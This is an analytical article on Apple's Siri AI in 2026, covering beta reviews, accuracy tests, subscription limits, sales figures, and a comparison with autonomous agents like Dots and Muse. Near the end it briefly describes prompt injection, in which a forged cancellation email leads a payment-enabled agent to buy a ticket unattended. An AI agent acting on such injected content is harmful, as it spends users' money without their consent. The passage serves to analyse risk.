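Siri AI had more trouble with obscure or very local facts. iDrop's reviewer asked whether the Toronto Public Library allowed food. Siri AI cited the rules of nearby university libraries and happened to get the right answer, while Gemini cited the correct rule. Jones asked where the singer Alice Merton was performing. Siri AI said she had no upcoming dates in the United States and missed a concert in Germany less than a week away. ChatGPT got this wrong too. Siri AI handled a question about a better-known singer's concert in Detroit well, along with a follow-up about how to buy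 tickets.

In the library case, the links below the answer revealed the mistake. Jones reported that Siri AI gave its sources for every question, while Apple says only that answers "may" include links. But Gizmodo's reviewer noticed that some facts came from websites they would not consider reputable.

Reviewers disagreed about how often Siri AI made things up. Techlicious's comparison found no invented answers in two weeks, while Moren and Gizmodo's reviewer both saw wrong answers. This is partly because they counted errors differently. Techlicious's reviewer treated the false statement about phone calls as a failure to find something, but it would have misinformed someone relying on it just as much as an invented answer.

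### Conversation

Follow-up questions worked for nearly every tester who described them. Siri AI showed Techlicious's reviewer an earlier payment instead of the latest one, but when the reviewer pointed out the mistake, it looked again and found the right one.

Several reviewers liked Siri AI's manner. Business Insider found its answers shorter and less flattering than those of other chatbots, and iDrop preferred them to Gemini's for quick questions but not for exploring a subject in depth. Siri AI carried nothing over between conversations. iDrop liked this because an error in an old chat couldn't affect a new one, but people who want a chatbot to remember their preferences may well see it as a defect.

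By September, Jason Cipriani had come to appreciate not having to choose a model or mode for each question. He wrote in TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* that Gemini felt less unified on Android phones.

### Voice and dictation

Reviewers disagreed about dictation, probably in part because they used different devices. Engadget's reviewer found it much more accurate, particularly with punctuation, whereas Mayo thought it was still a bit behind. Mayo also said Siri AI usually understood a request even when the transcription contained mistakes.

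Apple's best dictation works only on its newest devices, and Popular Science's *Every cool thing you can do with Apple's new Siri AI app* (2026) notes that the same is true of the controls for how expressive Siri sounds. Engadget's reviewer described using those controls, so they probably had a qualifying phone. Mayo did not name a device.

Business Insider's reviewer, who does not have an American accent, wrote that in the first beta, Siri AI sometimes misunderstood them and Gemini usually didn't.

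### Speed

Siri AI was a little slower than the old Siri in Techlicious's comparison, and slowest when it needed the web. Stuff's reviewer waited a few seconds for each answer that came from a server. Moren noticed a pause before Siri AI found a podcast episode while he was driving, but he would never have attempted the search with the old Siri. Digital Trends found Spotlight much faster than before, though its comment was about searching on the phone.

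All of these are impressions. Velasco timed how quickly apps opened but did not publish times for Siri AI's answers. Google Maps opened in 0.88 seconds on iOS 26 and 0.53 seconds on iOS 27.

### How much the reviews can establish

Reviewers using their own data and no script got results much like the ones in the keynote, which is good evidence that Siri AI could do what Apple had shown. The reviews are much weaker evidence of how often it succeeded.

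Many reviewers described only five to fifteen requests and chose the most striking ones, so their articles can't show whether Siri AI succeeded 80% or 95% of the time. Even at 80%, the best figure reported for Apple's unreleased features in March 2025, an assistant would get five independent requests in a row right about a third of the time. Larger tests came after the release. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), for example, describes 125 requests.

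Using Siri AI for a long time can also bias a tester's judgment of it. Gizmodo's reviewer needed about two weeks to learn what it could and couldn't do. After that, a person tends to ask for things that work, so the assistant seems to improve even if the software stays the same.

The lack of a common test also makes the reviews hard to compare. Stuff's Dan Grabham tried to provide one by putting the same ten questions to Siri AI and Gemini, and later to ChatGPT. The questions were meant to test reasoning, memory, honesty and creativity (Grabham, 2026, *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*). One asked who won the 2034 World Cup, to see whether the model would invent an answer. Another asked the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. That puzzle is so famous that a model may remember the answer, five cents.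 None of the ten questions required Siri AI to find anything in the user's own data, and access to that data is its main advantage over the other two.

Many of the reviewers write about Apple for a living. Such writers are more likely to use Apple's apps for everything, and they had put up with the old Siri for years, so a merely competent assistant could impress them greatly. Their reports can still be honest, and Moren and Jones both listed plenty of errors. *Siri AI reaction*, from the video production site RedShark News, was less enthusiastic, calling the assistant late and not groundbreaking, but finally functional.

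The specific weaknesses that several reviewers reported are more trustworthy than their overall verdicts. Engadget and Techlicious independently found the same problem with Gmail, and Gizmodo, Engadget and Mayo all ran into limits on the actions Siri could perform. Asking different questions would not have removed either problem.

### What Apple fixed before the release

Apple corrected some faults during the summer. In June, the Siri app did not save conversations for Stuff, but in July it saved them for Gizmodo's reviewer and for Moren, though Moren still found a few blank entries. Apple may also have changed how long the app keeps conversations. Gizmodo reported a default of 30 days, while another Tom's Guide article said the app keeps them forever unless the user changes the setting.

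For most other faults, no reviewer reported repeating the failed request on a later beta, so it's unclear whether Apple fixed them. Christoffel was still enthusiastic three days before the release and described three more successes in *Siri AI is coming* (2026), but these don't show whether Apple had fixed the earlier faults.

A few testers hardly got to use Siri AI. In *Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one user reported asking the assistant for the date of the next Friday the 13th and repeatedly getting the reply "Uh oh, something went wrong." Another had seen the same error since the first beta. In *Siri ai not working*, a user who had cleared the waiting list still could not use the assistant. An Apple employee referred them to the list of known issues.

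The owner of an iPhone 15 Pro reported in *iOS 27 beta 3/4* (2026) that the phone never enrolled in Siri AI and that the old Siri had stopped answering too. Resetting the settings, changing the region and creating a new Apple account didn't help. Apple's system showed more than ten similar reports. Some people with enrolment problems enrolled after going back to iOS 26 and setting up their phones as new, but this owner was still looking for the cause on 15 September, the day after Apple released Siri AI to the public.

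## September to December 2026: release, wider testing and the move to agents

Apple released Siri AI, still in beta, on 14 September 2026 as part of iOS 27 and the matching updates for its other devices. It worked only in English and ran on the hardware Apple had listed in June, as well as the new iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max. It was not available in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Two weeks later, *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* (Christoffel, 2026) explained which products could run it.

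Apple's release announcement, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), includes a fairly demanding example. A user asks what a relative suggested doing on an upcoming visit. Siri AI finds a message about baking a family recipe together, finds the recipe in an older email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list in Reminders. That takes two searches and an action, and each step depends on the one before.

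Apple promised less for other companies' apps in the announcement. Users could "continue" to text a friend in WhatsApp or play a book on Audible, which suggests that the older Siri could already do both. They would "soon" be able to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, find a homework assignment in Notability and add a restaurant to the travel app Tripsy.

### The updates since the release

| Date in 2026 | Version | What it changed for Siri AI |
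|---|---|---|
| 14 September | iOS 27 | General release in English |
| 16 September | iOS 27.2, first beta | Developers could test five more languages |
| 26 October | iOS 27.2 | French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, and recall of past conversations |
| 16 November | iOS 27.3, second beta | Paid plans that raise the daily limits |
| Early December | iOS 27.3, third beta | Four more languages and many more actions in Apple's own apps |

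At its iPhone event, Apple promised the five languages for October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, and it met that date. This promise was much safer than those of 2024. Christoffel (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* that the languages were already in the first beta, two days after the public release.

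The new languages also made the European exclusion more noticeable, because French, Spanish and Portuguese are all official EU languages. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) put it in the headline.

Memory is probably the most important new ability in iOS 27.2. In the summer betas, Siri AI started each conversation from nothing, but it can now recall earlier ones, so a user can ask about a restaurant it recommended before, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). But an old mistake can now carry over into a new conversation, and one reviewer of the summer betas had been glad that this didn't happen.

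The update also added suggested actions in Messages, according to Pandey (2026), in *Everything new in iOS 27.2*.

### Daily limits, and what a subscription buys

Four days before the release, Apple confirmed that Siri AI would have daily limits and that people could pay for more use (iClarified, *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits*, 2026). PhoneArena said this was the first time Apple had tied a Siri capability to a subscription tier.

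The details followed on 16 November. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's support page and reproduces its comparison of plans.

| Plan | Siri AI and other server features | Apple's Cloud Pro model in Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Standard limit | No |
| iCloud+ with 50 GB | Standard limit | No |
| iCloud+ with 200 GB | Up to 2 times the standard limit | Yes |
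| iCloud+ with 2 TB | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access |
| iCloud+ with 6 TB | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times the access |
| iCloud+ with 12 TB | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times the access |

In June, Apple said that most iCloud+ subscriptions would raise the limits on Siri AI use. Four of the five plans do, but the cheapest, which has 50 GB of storage, has the same limits as a free account.

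Apple calls the standard limit "generous" but gives no number, so twenty times that limit is also unknown. The limit may vary with the complexity of a request and server load. It applies separately to each device and each type of feature, so a person with an iPhone and a Mac has an allowance on each.

When users reach the limit, Siri AI pauses what Apple calls "advanced requests" until the next reset. Timers and calendar entries keep working. Finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email would presumably count as advanced, since a server model has to read the email. If so, users who reach the limit would have roughly what the older Siri could do.

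AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) says both the limits and the charges will start with the next update, but Apple's own wording ties only the paid increases to the limits to that version. AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) reports that Apple is blocking the paid increases in some countries without giving a reason.

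### David Pogue's 125 requests

David Pogue, a technology writer who had used the beta all summer, ran the largest test of the released version. In release week he gave Siri AI 125 requests he had made up, to see how often it got things right. They ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?"

The second of these is much harder than it sounds. Messages are unlikely to contain the words "waiting on me", so Siri AI has to find unanswered questions and unfinished promises across several conversations and decide which still matter.

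Pogue called the new Siri a "life changer" that replaces most Google searches and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Jason Snell of Six Colors agreed that it "really works" and reported some surprising successes and "a few failures".

Snell's summary doesn't include a count, but if "a few" means five to ten, Siri AI succeeded 92% to 96% of the time. That would be far better than the two-thirds to 80% that Apple's unreleased version reportedly managed in March 2025, though Apple's testers may well have used harder requests.

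Even an exact count would leave the failure rate quite uncertain. Suppose eight requests failed, or 6.4%. If Pogue had drawn his requests at random from everything people ask, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. But he chose them after a summer of learning what Siri AI can do, so other people's failure rates could easily be higher.

Snell thought the failures showed that Apple needs to connect Siri AI to more apps, especially Health. Health data fits none of the twelve app categories whose actions work with Siri AI. A user who asked about their last workout got the reply "Nothing found in Calendar". The model had apparently processed the question correctly, but Siri AI searched the wrong app. A better language model would not fix this unless Apple also let it search the Health app.

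### One day with the released version

Pogue also published a log of his requests over about 24 hours, most of them during a trip from New York to a festival in Austin. *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) gives the wording of each request and usually the answer, so readers can judge the results themselves.

| Request | What Siri AI did |
|---|---|
| What time is the flight? (asked on the watch) | Gave the flight number and departure time |
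| How long is the drive from home to Providence with a stop in Middletown? | Gave both legs and added them up correctly |
| What is my Omni Hotels number? | Found it while the hotel clerk waited |
| What was the barbecue restaurant from the last visit to Austin? | Named it, based on old photos |
| Josh Rubin said he had worked for CNN. What was his role? | Quoted the job and years from an email |
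| Bring up the photo of me with Tim Cook | Found nothing |
| Where is the closest food of any kind? | Sent him to a vending machine in a locked building |
| Send this to Nicki (a photo just taken) | Sent it |

Of the first 14 requests in the log, 12 appear to have worked. Seven of the 14 depended mainly on facts in Pogue's mail, notes or photos, and Siri AI answered six of those. The restaurant question resembles the request in Apple's withdrawn 2024 commercial, in which someone half remembers an occasion and needs a name.

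The photo request failed because Pogue had never labelled Cook in his photo library, and Siri AI replied that there were no such photos. When he asked for photos of himself at Apple Park instead, Siri AI found them. Pogue knew that the picture existed and tried again, but someone less sure might have believed the first reply. Testers of the summer betas had seen the same problem with phone calls and reminders.

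The vending machine was the closest food, about 450 feet away, but it was inside a secure federal building, so Pogue ran another block to the hotel in 98-degree heat. Siri AI had the machine's location but evidently no information about who could enter the building.

Apple's safety rules may require confirmation before sending data, but Pogue describes no such step in his account of sending the photo. Having to confirm would have been irritating here, because his wife had just asked for the picture and he was looking at it, but always requiring confirmation would also catch the occasional photo about to go to a different contact with the same name.

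Pogue picked a hectic day to show what Siri AI could do, so his result of 12 out of 14 is weak evidence of how often it works for other people. The log is better evidence of how people might use it. He had largely stopped opening apps, and asked short questions while packing, queuing and walking.

Other writers found it hard to change their habits. Snell had trained himself so well to avoid Siri that he kept forgetting to try it. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, had the same difficulty and thought people would also have to overcome fifteen years of distrust. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, had used Siri for only a few tasks, so found Pogue's list helpful. If even people who write about Apple for a living forget to use Siri, many ordinary owners have probably not discovered most of what Siri AI can do.

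Heer called it "really capable software" but complained that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. The older Siri sent commands like this straight to the right code. Siri AI may lose time checking whether a request needs something more complicated.

### Against ChatGPT and Gemini

Direct comparisons are weaker evidence. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* tested Siri AI on five jobs that the reviewer normally uses ChatGPT's voice mode for, and it did better than the reviewer expected. Five jobs are too few to establish which assistant is better. Grabham's summer comparisons tested early betas.

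A fair comparison would have to give each assistant the same mail, calendar and photos. This is difficult because Siri AI searches what is on the phone, while Gemini searches accounts the user has connected, so the result depends partly on where the tester keeps their data. The tester would also need to write the questions before trying either assistant, and count a confident wrong answer separately from a reply that nothing was found.

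### What Apple's sales figures can and cannot show

Apple reported its September-quarter results on 2 November. Revenue rose 12% to $114.5 billion, and full fiscal-year revenue reached a record $479 billion (Tsai, 2026, *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*). The iPhone brought in $57.6 billion (Blake, 2026, *Apple Hits Record $114.5B Revenue in John Ternus' First Report as CEO*). That was 17.5%, or about $8.6 billion, more than a year earlier, and the increase made up roughly 70% of the company's revenue growth that quarter.

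The timing makes it hard to credit Siri AI with this, because it was on general release for only about two weeks of the quarter. Some people may have bought a new iPhone in anticipation, but Apple's figures don't distinguish them from those who wanted a better camera or needed to replace an old phone. Apple had also raised its prices across the board, so part of the increase in revenue came from higher prices rather than extra phones.

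The other product lines don't show a clear effect either. Six Colors' *Apple announces record $114.5B fourth-quarter results* (2026) reports that Mac revenue rose 23.7% while iPad revenue fell 10.4%, although Siri AI runs on recent models of both.

Regional sales are a slightly better test. Apple's finance chief said that the iPhone had its best year in every region where the company reports sales, including Greater China and Europe. Siri AI wasn't available on iPhones in mainland China or the EU, so strong iPhone sales did not depend on it. However, Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that sales in China fell more than $1 billion short of analysts' estimates in the September quarter. Siri AI's absence could have contributed to that, but other markets had it for only two weeks of the quarter.

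Apple did not report how many people use Siri AI, how often they use it, or whether they like it. *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (Quintet, 2026) reported that the finance chief gave no figures and said it was early to judge how requests split between the device and Private Cloud Compute. Cloud services had record sales that quarter, but Apple was not yet selling higher Siri AI limits.

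The December quarter will cover Siri AI's first full three months. It will also include Christmas, new products and higher memory costs, so the sales figures may be no easier to interpret. The number of people who reach the daily limit would be a much better measure of demand, if Apple published it.

### What an agent does that Siri AI does not

While reviewers were getting used to the new Siri, the leading AI companies had moved on to personal agents. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects.

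Meta has a competing agent called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That shows interest on a large scale, but not how many people trust the agent with their errands every week.

The distinction between an assistant and an agent is unclear, since Siri AI can already carry out several steps for one request. Useful criteria are what the software is allowed to start, what information it keeps and what it can complete.

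| | Siri AI in iOS 27.2 | A personal agent such as Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Carries out a task when the user asks | Can begin a task without a new request |
| Remember | Past conversations, and the content on the device | Also the goal and the progress made so far, for as long as the task lasts |
| Complete | Actions that an app's developer has declared | Whatever the connected accounts and websites allow, including purchases |

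If an airline cancels a flight overnight and emails the passenger, Siri AI does nothing until the passenger asks about the flight. It can then find the email, look up alternatives on the web and add a new flight to the calendar. But Apple has no category of action for buying a ticket, so the passenger has to book it in the airline's app or on its website.

An agent with access to its owner's mail and a payment card could detect the cancellation, compare the remaining seats and buy one before other passengers wake up. It would have to remember, perhaps from a conversation weeks earlier, that the owner must arrive by noon. If it bought the wrong ticket, the owner might not find out until morning.

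Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, partly fills this gap. Users can schedule an automation and have one of Apple's server models handle a step in it. But they have to work out the steps in advance, whereas an agent works them out from the goal.

### Apple's own agent

Apple is evidently working on an agent too. Pandey (2026) reported in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* on 20 November that new job listings describe one that could complete complex tasks for the user and compete with Muse and Dots. The listings show that Apple is hiring for the project, but not that it has a working product or when it will ship. Apple has already had to abandon one design for Siri that it had been confident of releasing.

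Several of Apple's rules would make an agent hard to build. Some app actions require an unlocked phone, so an agent couldn't perform them overnight while the phone is locked. Private Cloud Compute deletes a user's data after answering, but an agent that checks for a cheaper fare all week needs its goal and progress to be stored somewhere. Apple could store them on the phone or encrypted in iCloud, and send them to a server each time the agent runs.

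Apple would also have to either add action categories for shopping and travel and persuade companies to support them, or let its agent operate websites as a person does, which is less predictable.

An agent would also use the servers far more. One that checks a mailbox every ten minutes runs 144 times a day, even if it never finds anything to do. A small model on the phone could do most of that checking, but the multi-step work that follows would still need a large one. Apple could charge for that work through the new subscription tiers.

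### Is Apple late again?

Chawake (2026) argues in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind in the next contest between ecosystems. Apple's usual schedule, with a preview of its main software in June and a release in September, supports this. An agent on that schedule would reach the public in September 2027 at the earliest, about a year after Dots. By then people will have connected their accounts to other agents and learned how to use them.

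Delays to Siri also matter more to Apple than they used to, because its hardware increasingly depends on Siri. 9to5Mac noted that the new watches and AirPods rely on Siri AI for some features. In an article about the HomeView, Apple's new home device, the newsletter Stratechery asked how many people would buy expensive devices "based on subpar AI".

Chawake's claim that Apple can move only once a year is weaker. iOS 27.2 added memory and five languages six weeks after the main release, and iOS 27.3 will add more actions. Apple could introduce parts of an agent in the same way. Apple was slow with Siri mostly because the software failed too often, and a faster release schedule would not have fixed that.

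That experience is also a reason to wait. Pogue could laugh about the vending machine because he saw the mistake and walked on. If an agent had ordered and paid for his lunch, he would have paid for food he couldn't reach. An agent working overnight removes the easy check that happens when someone asks a question and reads the answer.

Prompt injection also becomes more dangerous with agents. A false cancellation email that might lead Siri AI to give a wrong answer could lead an agent with a payment card to buy a ticket. Siri AI's confirmation prompts are little help if the user is asleep, so there is a good case for not letting it spend money unattended.

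Waiting has done Apple little commercial harm so far. It had a record September quarter without an agent, and people who want one can use another company's on their iPhone, although it won't have the access to their messages and apps that Apple's would. Apple's earlier mistake, advertising a Siri that didn't work, led to a $250 million settlement and lost the company a good deal of trust.

However, these arguments mostly concern purchases and messages, which are hard to undo. They don't explain why Siri AI can't do simpler things unprompted. One user asked it to set up a daily notification with the weather, the day's appointments and important news, and it failed. Apple could also have Siri AI watch for a cancelled flight, look up the alternatives and wake the owner to choose one. A fake email could still cause a false alarm, but the owner could check with the airline before paying for anything.
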